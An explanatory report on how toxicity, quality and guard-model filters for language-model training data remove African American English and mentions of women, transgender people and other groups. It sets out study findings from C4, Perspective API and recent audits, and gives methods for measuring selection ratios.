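Researchers often build datasets of abuse by searching Twitter for offensive words, which can over-represent people who use those words casually. Davidson, Bhattacharya and Weber (2019), in *Racial Bias in Hate Speech and Abusive Language Detection Datasets*, trained a simple classifier on each of five such datasets. They then ran the classifiers on two sets of tweets, one from users whose language was statistically associated with Black Americans (mostly African American English, or AAE) and one from users whose language was associated with white Americans.

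A second experiment compared the two groups' tweets only where they contained the same word, either a form of the n-word common in AAE or "bitch". The table gives the rate at which classifiers flagged the first group's tweets divided by the rate for the second group's.

| Training data and label | All tweets | Tweets with the n-word form | Tweets with "bitch" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Davidson 2017, hate speech | 2.57 | 0.90 | 1.15 |
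| Davidson 2017, offensive | 2.65 | 1.20 | 1.00 |
| Founta 2018, hate speech | 1.81 | 0.98 | 2.73 |
| Founta 2018, abusive | 2.24 | 1.30 | 0.96 |
| Golbeck 2017, harassment | 1.40 | 1.10 | 1.09 |
| Waseem and Hovy 2016, sexism | 1.72 | 1.48 | 1.02 |
| Waseem 2016, sexism | 1.99 | 1.55 | 1.20 |

Most of the gaps shrank, which suggests that vocabulary explains much of the difference. The n-word form appeared fifteen times as often in the first group's tweets. But some gaps remained and one grew, so those two words can't explain all of it.

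These are ratios of flagging rates, and they look more dramatic than the selection ratios used for a corpus. The classifier in the second row flagged 17.3% of one group's tweets and 6.5% of the other's. If a developer deleted every flagged tweet, 82.7% of the first group's tweets and 93.5% of the second's would remain, a selection ratio of 0.88.

Sap, Card and colleagues (2019), in *The Risk of Racial Bias in Hate Speech Detection*, found that the more a tweet's wording in the Davidson data resembled African American English (AAE), the more likely raters were to have called it offensive (a correlation of 0.42). A classifier trained on those labels exaggerated the pattern. Among tweets that raters had not called offensive, it wrongly flagged 46.3% of those in AAE and 9.0% of those in White-aligned English. A classifier trained on the Founta data wrongly flagged 26.0% of the non-abusive tweets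 in AAE as abusive, and 4.5% of those in White-aligned English.

To find out whether raters were misreading the dialect, Sap and colleagues had paid online workers rate 1,351 tweets, with five ratings per tweet from each of three separate groups. One group saw only the tweet. The researchers told the second group which dialect the tweet was probably in, and asked the third to consider the author's likely race. The results for AAE tweets were:

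| Information given | Could offend someone | Offends the rater |
|---|---|---|
| Tweet only | 42.5% | 26.9% |
| Likely dialect | 33.1% | 23.2% |
| Author's likely race | 30.1% | 18.0% |

All the differences from the first group were statistically significant except the drop from 26.9% to 23.2%. The tweets' wording never changed, so the label depended partly on what the rater knew. The experiment doesn't show which label was right. Sap and colleagues acknowledge that raters may have softened their answers to avoid seeming prejudiced, and three-quarters of them were white.

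### How raters' own views affect the labels

Raters can also disagree about whether a text is toxic even when they all understand it. This is the most direct way for a viewpoint to influence a filter.

Sap, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2021), in *Annotators with Attitudes*, asked 641 Americans to rate 15 posts and answer questions about their beliefs. Five of the posts expressed prejudice against Black people without slurs or swearing, such as "Where is white history month?" and "I don't like black doctors, it's just my preference". Conservative raters found these posts less racist than liberal raters did (a correlation of −0.44). Raters who scored higher on a scale of racist beliefs also found them less racist, and this correlation was stronger (−0.57). Conservatives were somewhat more likely to find swearing offensive (0.17).

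The effects were much smaller for AAE. Raters with more racist beliefs were slightly more likely to call AAE posts racist (0.09). Black and white raters did not differ in how offensive they found these posts.

A second study, in which 173 people rated 571 posts, was closer to ordinary data labelling. Conservatives rated AAE posts as more offensive and more racist. Raters with racist beliefs again found the anti-Black posts less offensive, but political leaning was no longer significantly associated with ratings of those posts. The effect of political leaning on ratings of anti-Black posts is therefore less certain than the effect of racist beliefs.

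Researchers usually combine several ratings into one label, which can magnify such differences. Suppose each liberal rater has a 60% chance of calling a certain post toxic and each conservative rater has a 40% chance. With three raters and a majority vote, an all-liberal panel would label it toxic 65% of the time and an all-conservative panel 35% of the time, so the gap grows from 20 points to 30. Some researchers have deliberately chosen liberal raters, according to the 2021 study. Others have used activists, but that doesn't guarantee better labels for dialect. Feminist and anti-racism activists labelled the data in the last row of the table of flagging rates, and in that row the classifier called tweets in the first group sexist almost twice as often.

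The instructions given to raters matter too. *Bye Bye PERSPECTIVE API* (Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues, 2026) compares the public definition of toxicity used by Jigsaw's classifier, Perspective, with the instructions for labelling its training data. Under the public definition, which is the usual one, a rude or unreasonable comment is toxic only if it is also likely to make people leave the discussion. The labelling instructions treated either condition as enough, so a rater could mark a polite comment as toxic because its opinion was likely to drive others away. Unpopular opinions seem especially vulnerable to this rule, though nobody appears to have counted how often raters applied it that way.

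These findings make it plausible that filters pick up their raters' opinions, but most of the evidence concerns statements about race. No raters in these studies judged civil arguments about topics such as taxes or nuclear power. The 2021 study included a small test of Perspective, whose scores for anti-Black posts correlated more strongly with the ratings of people with more racist beliefs (0.29) than with those of other people (0.17). The difference narrowly missed statistical significance, and the researchers call the test a pilot.

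### Newer classifiers make fewer of these mistakes, but still make them

Commercial systems still had the identity-word problem in 2025. Hartmann, Oueslati and colleagues (2025), in *Lost in Moderation*, sent more than five million queries to moderation services from OpenAI, Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Jigsaw. The services often relied on words such as "black" to detect hate speech. They over-flagged reclaimed slurs and counter-speech (text that quotes or answers hate to oppose it) and missed implicit hate. OpenAI's and Amazon's services did slightly better than the others.

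Language models can take more account of context. Sabadin and colleagues tested three guard models, which are language models trained to judge whether a message is safe, alongside the word list and a conventional classifier. The English results were:

| System | Harmless sentences flagged | Implicit hate missed |
|---|---|---|
| Word list | 52.7% | 60.7% |
| Conventional classifier | 51.8% | 42.1% |
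| Qwen3Guard, small | 41.3% | 15.0% |
| Qwen3Guard, large | 26.2% | 8.6% |
| PolyGuard | 60.7% | 0.7% |

The large Qwen3Guard model did better than the word list and the conventional classifier on both measures. PolyGuard caught nearly all the hate but raised more false alarms than the word list. PolyGuard did best in English at ranking hateful sentences above harmless ones, regardless of the cut-off, scoring 0.87 (0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect). Individual human annotators scored 0.99 on a comparable measure, partly because the English test kept only sentences most of them agreed on. The larger models did much better than the small one in nine of eleven languages, but hardly any better in Arabic or in Hindi written in Latin letters.

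Filters still often flag harmless uses of reclaimed slurs. In 2021, four systems wrongly flagged between about 60% and 82% of HateCheck's examples of such uses, and in 2026 the small Qwen3Guard model flagged 52%. The 2026 results are limited because the test used guard models outside their intended task, which is normally to judge requests to an assistant. The researchers also work for or advise a company that develops a competing approach to detecting harm.

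HateCheck wasn't designed to test dialect, and recent evidence on dialect is more limited. In *How AI Fails*, Ghimire (2025) ran an older but still popular classifier, toxic-bert, on 10,000 tweets in AAE and 10,000 in standard American English. The average toxicity score was 0.28 for AAE and 0.15 for standard English. But the median for AAE was only about 0.05, so a minority of high-scoring tweets produced much of the difference. *Dialect vs Demographics* (2026) cites evidence that reward models, which score a language model's answers during post-training, also tend to give AAE lower scores. A developer could therefore replace a toxicity filter and still penalise the dialect in post-training.

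### Perspective API is about to close

Many findings about toxicity filters depend on Perspective API, Jigsaw's online classifier service. Hartmann and colleagues found 241 papers that used or studied it, including 29 that used it to filter training data. According to its *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period*, Jigsaw will run the service until December 31, 2026, and will not directly help users move to another tool.

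After that date, nobody will be able to repeat a study by sending the same texts to the service. Repeating one was already difficult, because Jigsaw retrained the model without giving users fixed versions. When researchers rescored a well-known set of prompts with a later version, the number labelled toxic fell by 49%. Perspective also scored only the first 501 characters of each text, so a developer who sent it whole web pages would have judged each one by its opening sentences.

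Perspective's closure also leaves the cause of its errors unsettled. Jigsaw never documented who the raters were, so outsiders could show that Perspective over-flagged AAE but couldn't tell whether the raters, their instructions or the choice of comments was responsible. Hartmann and colleagues have published scores for 5.9 million texts from 77 datasets, which people can use to check old results but not to score a new corpus.

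Each of the obvious replacements has a drawback. Detoxify, an open classifier, was trained on Jigsaw's data, so it applies the same definition of toxicity. OpenAI can change the model behind its moderation service without changing the name. Llama Guard and ShieldGemma let users write their own definition of harm, so two studies using the same model may measure different things. An auditor should choose a model with downloadable weights, keep a copy of the exact version, and record the threshold and any instructions.

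### Could the differences be real?

Classifiers flag text containing identity words more often partly because more of it is abusive. In the count above, even a perfect classifier would flag 58% of comments containing "gay" and 9% of the others. Unequal flagging rates alone therefore don't prove bias. A test for bias should compare how often the classifier flags *harmless* text of each kind.

The objection is harder to answer for dialect. The 2019 study by Sap and colleagues assumed that tweets are equally toxic on average across dialects. Davidson and colleagues conceded that they couldn't rule out real differences in content, and Ghimire counted every tweet as harmless when calculating false alarms. The comparison of 46.3% with 9.0% is the best answer in these studies, because it covers only tweets that human raters had judged inoffensive. But those tweets came from a keyword search and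 may be unusual.

A fair test would use matched sentences that say the same thing in two dialects, such as Ghimire's pair "She is at the library studying" and "She at the library studying". If a classifier scores the second as more toxic, the grammar must be responsible. In a pair from Sap and colleagues, Perspective scored "I saw him yesterday" at 6% and "I saw his ass yesterday" at 95%. AAE speakers understand the second sentence as harmless, but it contains a mild swear word, so the pair tests vocabulary as well as grammar. An auditor should include both kinds of pairs and report their results separately.

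People who speak the dialect should write or check the pairs, confirm that both versions mean the same thing, and judge whether either is hostile. Choosing raters by race isn't a substitute, since Black and white raters gave AAE posts similar ratings in the 2021 study. The judges shouldn't see the classifier's scores, and no classifier should decide which sentences count as harmless. Xu and colleagues used matched pairs of tweets in AAE and White-aligned English, but they relied on Perspective to separate the toxic pairs from the rest, which could have excluded some of the harmless AAE that Perspective misjudged.

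The auditor then runs the filter on both versions and counts the pairs where it removes only one. Suppose in 1,000 harmless pairs it removes only the AAE version 60 times and only the other version 15 times. If dialect made no difference, the two counts would be about equal. A gap that large would be very unlikely to arise by chance. It also couldn't arise because one group of writers is more abusive, since both versions in a pair have the same content.

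## Measure what a filter removes, by dialect

Matched sentences can show that a filter reacts to a dialect, but not how much of that dialect it deletes from a real corpus. A classifier could score the AAE version higher in every pair and still delete almost no AAE, if its threshold is high enough. To measure the loss, an auditor has to compare the corpus before and after filtering:

1. Save every document that reaches the filter, and record whether the filter kept it.
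2. Label the dialect of each document, using the same method for kept and removed documents.
3. For each dialect, divide the number of documents kept by the number that reached the filter. The rate for AAE divided by the rate for the comparison dialect is the selection ratio.
4. Ask speakers of the dialect to check a random sample of the labels, drawn from both removed and kept documents.

Few developers let outsiders take the first step, so the two most detailed studies of dialect and filtering both rely on C4.

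### What C4's blocklist removed

Dodge and colleagues compared the versions of C4 with and without the blocklist. With 395 million documents, there were too many to read, so they used a dialect labeller, a program that estimates a text's dialect from its words. Blodgett, Green and O'Connor built the labeller in *Demographic Dialectal Variation in Social Media* (2016), using 59.2 million tweets sent from known locations in the United States in 2013. They used census data to find the racial and ethnic make-up of each sender's neighbourhood, then trained a model to learn which words went with Black, white, Hispanic and Asian neighbourhoods. The model estimates how much of a new text's wording belongs to each of these four categories.

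Dodge and colleagues gave each document its most probable label. They treated the fourth category as "other".

| Label | Removed by the blocklist | Share of the documents left |
|---|---|---|
| AAE | 42% | 0.07% |
| Hispanic-aligned English | 32% | 0.09% |
| White-aligned English | 6.2% | 97.8% |
| Other | 7.2% | about 2% |

The blocklist removed 42% of documents labelled African American English (AAE) and 6.2% of those labelled White-aligned, so it was nearly seven times as likely to remove an AAE document. The selection ratio, which divides the share of AAE documents kept (58%) by the share of White-aligned documents kept (93.8%), was 0.62.

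The Hispanic-aligned figure is less reliable. Blodgett and colleagues weren't sure what their model had learned in that category and left it out of their own analysis. The model had put Spanish words, for instance, in the Asian category along with words from other foreign languages.

Dodge and colleagues had a program sort a random sample of 100,000 deleted pages into 50 clusters by their distinctive words. Only 16 clusters, with 31% of the pages, were largely sexual. Others concerned medicine, law and politics, religion, gaming and infant care, and some consisted of hate speech.

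They also searched for 22 kinds of identity mention, such as "Muslim", "Latina" and "bisexual". For each, they calculated the pointwise mutual information between the mention and the document's removal. This is the logarithm of the ratio of the removal rate for documents containing the mention to the removal rate for all documents. Mentions of sexual orientation scored highest, well above mentions of race or ethnicity.

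Many of those pages were probably pornographic. The researchers read a small sample of deleted pages and found that 22% of those mentioning "lesbian" and 36% of those mentioning "gay" were not offensive or sexual. If they read 50 pages for each word, as the percentages suggest, the true figures could be about 13% to 35% for "lesbian" and 24% to 50% for "gay".

### Work out the selection ratio

Deas, Vente and colleagues (2025), in *Data Caricatures*, applied the same labeller to C4 and 11 other corpora. They call the dialect African American Language. Because they published counts as well as percentages, anyone can work out C4's selection ratio:

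| | Before the blocklist | After | Kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| Labelled AAE | 447,032 | 280,604 | 62.8% |
| All other documents | 394.6 million | 364.7 million | 92.4% |

The selection ratio is 62.8% divided by 92.4%, or about 0.68, which is close to the ratio in the earlier study. By these counts the blocklist removed 37% of the AAE documents, compared with 42% in the earlier study. Small differences in how the two teams ran the labeller could explain the gap.

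If the blocklist had kept AAE documents at the same rate as all others, C4 would contain about 413,000 of them, roughly 133,000 more than it does. The blocklist reduced AAE's share of the corpus from one document in 884 to one in 1,301.

Document length is unlikely to explain this. The blocklist deletes long documents more often, but when Deas and colleagues sampled another web corpus, the AAE documents were about a third shorter than the White-aligned ones. An auditor should still count words as well as documents, because a filter that deletes the longest AAE documents removes a larger share of the dialect's text than of its documents.

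AAE makes up so little of C4 that removing AAE documents at a higher rate than others would barely change the balance of opinion on a national question. Suppose 1% of the documents in C4 supported some view before the blocklist, and that these included every AAE document. If the blocklist removed the view's other documents at the same rate as the rest of the corpus, the view's share would fall only to 0.96%. But a view that people expressed only in AAE would lose about a third of its share, so the blocklist could badly affect opinions specific to the communities that use AAE.

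### Find out why the dialect was already rare

Even without the blocklist, only 0.11% of C4 was labelled AAE, so something else must explain most of its rarity. Deas and colleagues found similarly low shares in other corpora, with 0.12% in both Dolma and RefinedWeb, 0.03% in OpenWebText and 0.007% in RedPajama. Their baseline, FineWeb-Edu, which keeps only educational pages, had 0.0009%. The highest figure was 0.18%, for a sample of the lightly filtered RedPajama-v2, although the counts printed beside it imply about 0.39%.

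These comparisons can't isolate the effect of any one filter, because the corpora also differ in where their text came from. The two versions of C4 differ only in whether the blocklist was applied, so comparing them would isolate its effect.

Deas and colleagues describe AAE as underrepresented relative to US demographics, but we can't predict a dialect's share of documents from a group's share of the population. Many African Americans don't speak AAE, and those who do may not use it when they write a job application or a product review. If 10% of web authors spoke AAE and wrote 5% of their pages in it, only 0.5% of pages would be in AAE before any filtering. C4 also contains a lot of text that almost nobody writes in AAE, such as the patents on Google's patent site, its largest single source.

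A better comparison uses similar kinds of text, such as forum posts before and after filtering. Deas and colleagues tried to trace the sources of C4's AAE documents but could match only 5% to a list of popular websites. Most of the matched documents came from entertainment sites, which publish song lyrics, and many others came from technology sites, a category that included social media and forums. A developer who left out forums could lose far more AAE than the blocklist removed.

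Earlier filters may also have removed some AAE text. The version of C4 without the blocklist had already been through the language detector and the rules on sentence length and punctuation. Blodgett and colleagues found that a popular language detector classified 13.2% of AAE tweets as non-English, compared with 7.6% of White-aligned ones. They read 300 tweets that this detector and Twitter's own had not recognised as English, and only three were clearly in another language.

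Those rates don't apply to C4, because its makers used a different detector and web pages usually contain more text than tweets. The share of text removed also depends on the threshold, which was 0.99 for C4. *Dolma* (2024) describes a test of that corpus's language filter on English from nine countries. The filter kept every document at a threshold of 0.5 and would have kept most, but not all, at 0.9.

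Dodge and colleagues also released a 1.1-billion-document version of C4 without the punctuation and length rules applied. An auditor could use it to test whether those rules remove a larger share of AAE than of other text. This seems plausible, since lyrics and casual messages often lack full stops. An auditor couldn't use it to study what the language detector removed, because it contains only pages the detector identified as English.

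### Have speakers check the labels

All these figures depend on the dialect labeller, which is the weakest part of the evidence. Blodgett and colleagues validated it on tweets. Spellings such as "sholl" for "sure" were strongly associated with the AAE category, and the habitual "be" (as in "I be tripping"), a well-known grammatical feature of AAE, was about 12 times as common in AAE-labelled tweets as in White-aligned ones. But tweets are very short, and *Racial Disparity in Natural Language Processing* (2017) notes that Black, Hispanic and younger Americans were markedly over-represented in Twitter's early years. A model trained on such data may not work on web pages.

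Deas and colleagues asked three native speakers of AAE, all with some training in linguistics or language technology, to check 1,054 of the C4 texts for any identifiable feature of the dialect.

| Labeller's probability of AAE | Documents in C4 | Speakers found AAE features |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5–0.6 | 41,930 | 44.7% |
| 0.6–0.7 | 12,913 | 36.3% |
| 0.7–0.8 | 4,319 | 36.7% |
| 0.8–0.9 | 922 | 30.9% |
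| 0.9 and above | 120 | 23.0% |

Weighted by the number of documents, about 42% of the AAE labels were confirmed. The labeller did worst where it was most confident. Many of the false hits were lists of search terms or rappers' names, such as Lil Wayne. A page of little else gives a word-based labeller strong evidence for AAE, whereas real conversation includes many ordinary words. Even on tweets, AAE grammar was most common at probabilities of 0.7 to 0.8 and less common above that.

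The check also covered only about a fifth of the 280,604 C4 documents labelled AAE, since the table's rows add up to about 60,000. In the other 220,000 or so, AAE was the most probable of the four labels but had a probability below 0.5. Nobody knows how many of those are really in AAE.

False hits distort the selection ratio only if the filter removes them at a different rate from genuine AAE. If they were equally common among kept and removed documents, excluding them would reduce both counts in proportion and leave AAE's retention rate unchanged. Suppose instead that 40% of the kept documents and 60% of the removed ones were genuine. The blocklist would then have kept 53% of the genuine AAE, and the selection ratio would be 0.57. If only 25% of the removed documents were genuine, it would have kept 73%, and the ratio would be 0.79.

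Deas and colleagues report that genuine AAE was more common among the removed texts, which suggests that 0.68 understates the loss. This finding rests on three people's judgements, and at most a quarter of the sample came from removed documents. A new study should draw half its sample from removed documents and half from kept ones.

The blocklist and the labeller can also respond to the same word. The list includes the form of the n-word that Davidson and colleagues found to be far more common in Black-aligned tweets. A document containing that word is more likely to be labelled AAE and certain to be deleted, even if the rest of it is in standard English. Some of the measured gap may come from this overlap. To find out how much, an auditor could strip every listed word from a copy of the documents, label the copy, and use the new labels to recalculate the removal rates for the original documents.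 If AAE still had a much higher removal rate, the overlap would not be the main cause.

Labellers also miss AAE, especially a few lines of it inside a long page of standard English. Checking only the documents labelled AAE won't reveal these misses. AAE is so rare in the remaining documents that a random sample would have to be enormous to contain many examples. It's more practical to sample from forums and comment pages, where casual writing is common.

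### Look at what survives

Counting the surviving documents is also a poor way to tell whether they represent the dialect well. Of the texts in filtered C4 that the speakers recognised as containing AAE features, they thought 51% were unlikely to be by a native speaker, and 70% of these didn't seem to be by a human. The rest included forum posts and marketing in which companies imitated AAE. The labeller also selected text in other varieties of English, including a passage in Hawaiian Creole.

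Song lyrics are another large component of the AAE-labelled text in C4. Nearly 15% of the AAE-labelled documents before blocklist filtering, and 12% after it, shared a run of at least eight tokens with a collection of hip-hop lyrics. These figures are probably too low, because the collection was incomplete and the search missed altered spellings. Lyrics are a real use of AAE, but they don't show how people use it in everyday conversation. A model trained mostly on lyrics and advertisements could learn a distorted version of the dialect.

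Some texts passed the blocklist because of how their writers spelled swear words. One writer had replaced most of a word with asterisks, and another had written "fuk". The blocklist would have deleted the same texts in ordinary spelling. A document can also survive because the site's own software masked the word.

The speakers judged 28.9% of the surviving AAE texts inappropriate for a language model to produce, and said that 24.5% reinforced stereotypes. Both percentages are weak evidence, because the speakers hardly agreed on which texts these were. Their agreement was 0.19 for appropriateness and −0.02 for stereotypes, on a scale where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect. They agreed much more, at 0.75, on whether a text contained AAE features. An auditor can therefore have some confidence in speakers' identification of the dialect, but should expect them to disagree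 about what belongs in a corpus.

The blocklist also changed the mix of grammar. Deas and colleagues used a second program to look for 17 grammatical features of AAE, and all of them became less frequent after filtering. The most common feature before filtering, the omission of "is" or "are" (as in "he running"), became far less prominent. Since AAE varies by region and class, the filter may have removed more of some speakers' text than others'. The program was not developed for web text, so this result is only suggestive.

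### Test newer filters too

C4's blocklist is old and crude, and many developers now use trained models instead. Deas and colleagues tested 16 automated filters for language, toxicity or quality on AAE documents (235,490 of them) and White-aligned documents, all from RedPajama-v2. Thirteen of the filters gave the AAE documents worse scores on average, and so would be more likely to remove them. Two of the three exceptions were quality filters that used Wikipedia as a reference, which is surprising because Wikipedia contains very little AAE.

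This test has two weaknesses. The researchers selected documents with an AAE probability of at least 0.8, the range in which speakers had confirmed fewer than a third of the C4 texts as AAE. Many of the supposed AAE documents may therefore have been lists of rappers and search terms, which a quality filter should score badly. The researchers also compared average scores rather than removal rates, so their results don't give a selection ratio for any of the filters.

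A second experiment compared tweets and hip-hop lyrics with transcripts of interviews with AAE speakers, which avoid the labelling problem. Eleven of the 16 filters favoured the transcripts over the other two, so much of what the filters penalise may be the style of lyrics and social media rather than AAE grammar. However, such transcripts are rare in the web text used to build corpora.

The toxicity classifier used for Dolma was one of the filters that scored AAE lower. Dolma's developers had found "little to no bias" in the same classifier when they compared comments from Reddit communities for different countries and regions. The share flagged as toxic differed by less than five percentage points between any two communities. The two results are compatible because the developers never tested AAE. They called location a "crude proxy" for dialect, and a community for an American city would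 mix AAE with much more text in other varieties. A gap of less than five points can also be large when a classifier flags few comments overall. For example, rates of 2% and 6% differ by only four points, but the second is three times the first.

### Use more than one way to identify a dialect

An auditor can also identify dialect by grammar instead of vocabulary. *Evaluating the Usage of African-American Vernacular English in Large Language Models* (2026) describes detectors for seven grammatical features, including the habitual "be" and "ain't". The detectors were 96% to 100% accurate on a small set of hand-labelled sentences from speech. They would be much less likely than a vocabulary-based method to mislabel a list of rappers' names as dialect. But accuracy is misleading for rare features. If the habitual "be" occurs in 1% of sentences, a detector that never reports it is 99% accurate.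 An auditor needs to know what share of the reported cases are real, and what share of the real cases the detector finds.

*Reinforcing Stereotypes of Anger* (2025) points out that grammar detectors cover only the features that academics have described, while dialects keep changing. Many detectors also depend on software that analyses sentence structure, which may work badly on AAE. When Blodgett and colleagues tested one such program, it correctly identified 80.4% of the grammatical relations they checked in White-aligned tweets, but only 64.0% in AAE tweets.

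Language models can also do the labelling. In *Evaluating Large Language Models on conversational African American English* (2026), researchers give a model the definition of one feature at a time, ask whether it occurs in a passage, and require the model to quote the exact words. An auditor can then have a speaker of the dialect check the quotation in seconds, without reading the whole document.

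Comparing how a filter treats the same text in different dialects doesn't require a labeller. For *Not Safe for All* (2026), researchers rewrote prompts for image generators in several dialects and ran them through safety filters. One filter wrongly flagged 15.6% of the harmless prompts in standard American English, 32.4% in AAE and 43.8% in Chicano English, a variety associated with Mexican Americans. The rate for Indian English was almost the same as for standard American English, and the rate for Jamaican English was lower. Another filter caught less of the toxic content when it was in dialect.

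The Chicano English result is a reason to investigate Hispanic-aligned text properly, because little is known about what the labeller's Hispanic category contains. An auditor can use rewritten texts alongside the before-and-after count. If a filter removes more AAE from the corpus and also flags more of the rewritten AAE, mislabelled documents are unlikely to be the whole explanation.

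## Measure what a filter removes, by author and by people mentioned

Besides using dialect, an auditor can recognise a group in a corpus by looking for text about its members or text they wrote. These can be different texts. A news report about a Muslim mayor may have a Christian author, and a Muslim plumber's page about boilers probably never mentions Islam. A filter that deletes a hate site removes many mentions of minority groups but nothing their members wrote.

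Text written by members of minority groups and text that mentions them therefore need separate tests. Mentions are easier to count, because software can search for names and identity words, whereas most web pages don't say who wrote them. Apart from the work on dialect, the main tests of toxicity filters count mentions. The main tests by author examined quality filters instead, so researchers know much less about whether toxicity filters remove what members of minority groups write.

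### Count mentions of named people

Stranisci and Hardmeier measured how seven filters change the mix of people a corpus mentions. They took five samples of about 103,000 English documents each from an August 2024 crawl. They used software to find people's names, then looked up each person's gender and origin in Wikidata, a public database connected to Wikipedia. They classed people as Western or "post-colonial", a category that also includes minorities in Western countries, such as African Americans. The samples averaged 128,025 mentions each. Two-thirds of these were of Western men and 4% were of post-colonial women.

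The table shows the percentage of each group's mentions that each filter removed.

| Filter | Western women | Western men | Post-colonial women | Post-colonial men |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| C4's word list | 4.2% | 2.3% | 3.0% | 1.6% |
| HateBase slur list | 0.5% | 0.4% | 0.9% | 0.6% |
| Perspective | 0.13% | 0.11% | 0.11% | 0.11% |
| Dolma's classifier | 0.9% | 0.3% | 0.7% | 0.3% |
| Profanity-check | 0.89% | 0.21% | 0.52% | 0.22% |
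| Quality filter (Wikipedia) | 12.7% | 15.1% | 11.2% | 17.2% |
| Quality filter (recommended web pages) | 33.1% | 44.6% | 33.4% | 42.6% |

The first five filters target toxicity. Within each origin, they removed mentions of women at a higher rate than mentions of men, apart from one tie. They removed so little that their effect on the corpus was small. C4's word list had the largest effect, lowering women's share of all mentions from 21.5% to 21.2%.

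Pornography probably explains part of the gap. Among the Western women whose mentions the toxicity filters removed, the most common occupation was pornographic actor, which wasn't among the top five before filtering. "Model" was similarly prominent in the removed mentions of post-colonial women. For men, the occupations in the removed mentions resembled the mix before filtering.

Only the slur list removed a larger share of post-colonial people's mentions than of Western people's for both sexes, the pattern one might expect from research on bias. C4's list removed Western people's mentions more often, and the three classifiers removed mentions of men of both origins at almost the same rate.

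C4's list most often matched "dick", "sex", "porn", "ass" and "nude". Dick is also a man's name in English-speaking countries, so the list may have removed some Western men because of their name. The slur list's most frequent matches included "slave" and "married to", and matching "married to" would remove ordinary biographies.

These percentages probably understate what C4's list does in practice. Stranisci and Hardmeier applied the list to single sentences, whereas C4's makers deleted every page that contained a listed word. If a page had ten harmless sentences about a woman and a banned word in an eleventh, the benchmark would count all ten mentions as kept, but C4 would include none of them.

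Toxicity classifiers also differ in which sentences they flag. Perspective flagged 459 sentences, compared with 2,155 for Profanity-check and 2,649 for Dolma's classifier. Profanity-check flagged only 35.8% of the sentences that Dolma's classifier did. An auditor who tests one classifier therefore can't assume that another removes the same text.

The two quality filters removed far more, and removed mentions of men more often than mentions of women. By the same calculation, the filter modelled on recommended web pages raised women's share of mentions to 24.7%. Both quality filters kept a larger share of the sentences that toxicity filters had flagged than of sentences overall, so the increase wasn't a side effect of removing abuse.

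The benchmark covers only people with a Wikidata entry, most of whom are at least slightly famous, so it provides little evidence about mentions of "my Nigerian neighbour" or "trans women". It also does not distinguish a sentence that insults a senator from one that praises her. Nobody checked how many of the removed sentences were harmless, so the gap between women and men may partly reflect how much abuse and pornography is about women.

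Filters for pictures can also treat groups unequally. Image generators learn from pictures paired with captions, and developers often keep only the pairs in which the caption fits the picture, according to a model called CLIP. *Who's in and who's out?* (Hong, Kohno and colleagues, 2024) examined a CLIP filter that kept the top 30% of pairs and found that it excluded data relating to LGBTQ+ people, older women and younger men at higher rates. Some of these groups were already scarce in the data, and the filter made them scarcer.

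### Check which sentences the percentages cover

A newer audit covers more kinds of identity and reports much larger differences. In *Epistemic Injustice in Language Models*, Stranisci, Pranav and colleagues (2026) tested four toxicity filters and three guardrails on sentences from the same crawl. They searched for gender and nationality terms as well as named people. The table shows how often five of the seven systems flagged sentences mentioning each group.

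| Group mentioned | C4's word list | Slur list | Dolma's classifier | Llama Guard | Qwen3Guard |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cisgender people | 48.5% | 5.7% | 23.0% | 21.5% | 43.6% |
| Transgender people | 76.8% | 3.5% | 20.5% | 38.1% | 68.3% |
| Men | 47.3% | 6.0% | 23.5% | 19.4% | 42.1% |
| Women | 61.4% | 6.0% | 25.5% | 30.1% | 56.5% |
| Western Europeans | 46.4% | 15.1% | 29.0% | 6.5% | 37.9% |
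| Central Americans | 99.3% | 0.2% | 8.1% | 95.9% | 98.7% |

Stranisci and colleagues conclude that filters and guardrails flag transgender people, women and Central Americans too often. The pattern is clear for C4's word list and the guardrails, but it doesn't hold for the slur list or Dolma's classifier, which flagged transgender mentions slightly less often than cisgender ones. It also doesn't hold for every minority group. Llama Guard flagged mentions of non-binary people about as often as mentions of men, and the third guardrail, MD-Judge, flagged them less often.

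The audit calculated the table's rates among 72,659 sentences that at least one filter had flagged, so they leave out the harmless sentences that every filter passed. The 77% figure for transgender people is therefore not the share of all sentences about them that C4's list deletes.

This can create a difference between groups that a filter treated identically. Suppose a word list flags 100 of the 10,000 sentences about each of two groups. Other filters flag another 100 sentences about the first group, but only 25 about the second. Among flagged sentences, the word list's rate is then 50% (100/200) for the first group and 80% (100/125) for the second, even though it flagged 1% of all sentences about each group.

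The share of sentences that a guardrail flags also depends on which sentences it is tested on. When Stranisci and colleagues ran the guardrails on 257,210 sentences that no filter had flagged, each one flagged only 1.5% to 4.2% of them. The guardrails' flags also tended to match those of C4's word list, so some of the differences between groups probably reflect how often the flagged sentences contained sexual words.

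If every sentence triggered at least one of the four filters, the filters' rates should add up to at least 100% for each group, but for cisgender people they add up to 77%. Either the set included sentences that no filter flagged, or the thresholds changed between the two steps.

Stranisci and colleagues have released their code and data, so an auditor could take every sentence that mentions each group, flagged or not, and calculate the share that each filter removes. People should then judge samples of the removed and kept sentences about each group to estimate how often each filter flags harmless ones.

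### Look up the pages behind a surprising number

The figures for Central Americans are extreme enough to need a separate explanation. Nearly every flagged sentence contained a word from C4's list, but almost none contained a slur, and Dolma's classifier labeled few as toxic. Stranisci and colleagues don't say what kind of page these sentences came from.

One guess is pornographic or escort sites that sort people by nationality. The audit uses United Nations regions, which place Mexico in Central America, so "Mexican" would count as Central American. C4's list also flagged unusually many of the sentences mentioning Eastern Asians (82.2%) and Eastern Europeans (76.2%), which is consistent with this guess but doesn't prove it. Another possibility is a single site that repeats the same menu on every page.

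The slur list's rate of 0.2% implies at least 400 Central American sentences, since one sentence out of fewer than 400 would round to more than 0.2%. But 400 sentences could come from a few pages. The audit's confidence intervals for these rates treat every sentence as independent, so they would be just as narrow if one site had supplied most of the sentences.

An auditor who finds a number like this should list the websites involved, count the sentences from each, and read at least one page per site. If most are adult sites, the finding matters less than it seems, because many developers exclude adult sites by address before they run any other filter, and those pages would never reach a word list. If most are news sites or immigrants' forums, the finding is serious.

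### Ask people, but sample fairly

In the audit, human annotators would keep 88.5% of the sentences that filters flagged and 91.3% of those that guardrails flagged. The annotators, two undergraduate linguistics students, read 500 sentences and decided whether to remove each one. They agreed on 85% of their decisions. Corrected for chance, their agreement was 0.46, where 0 is chance level and 1 is perfect.

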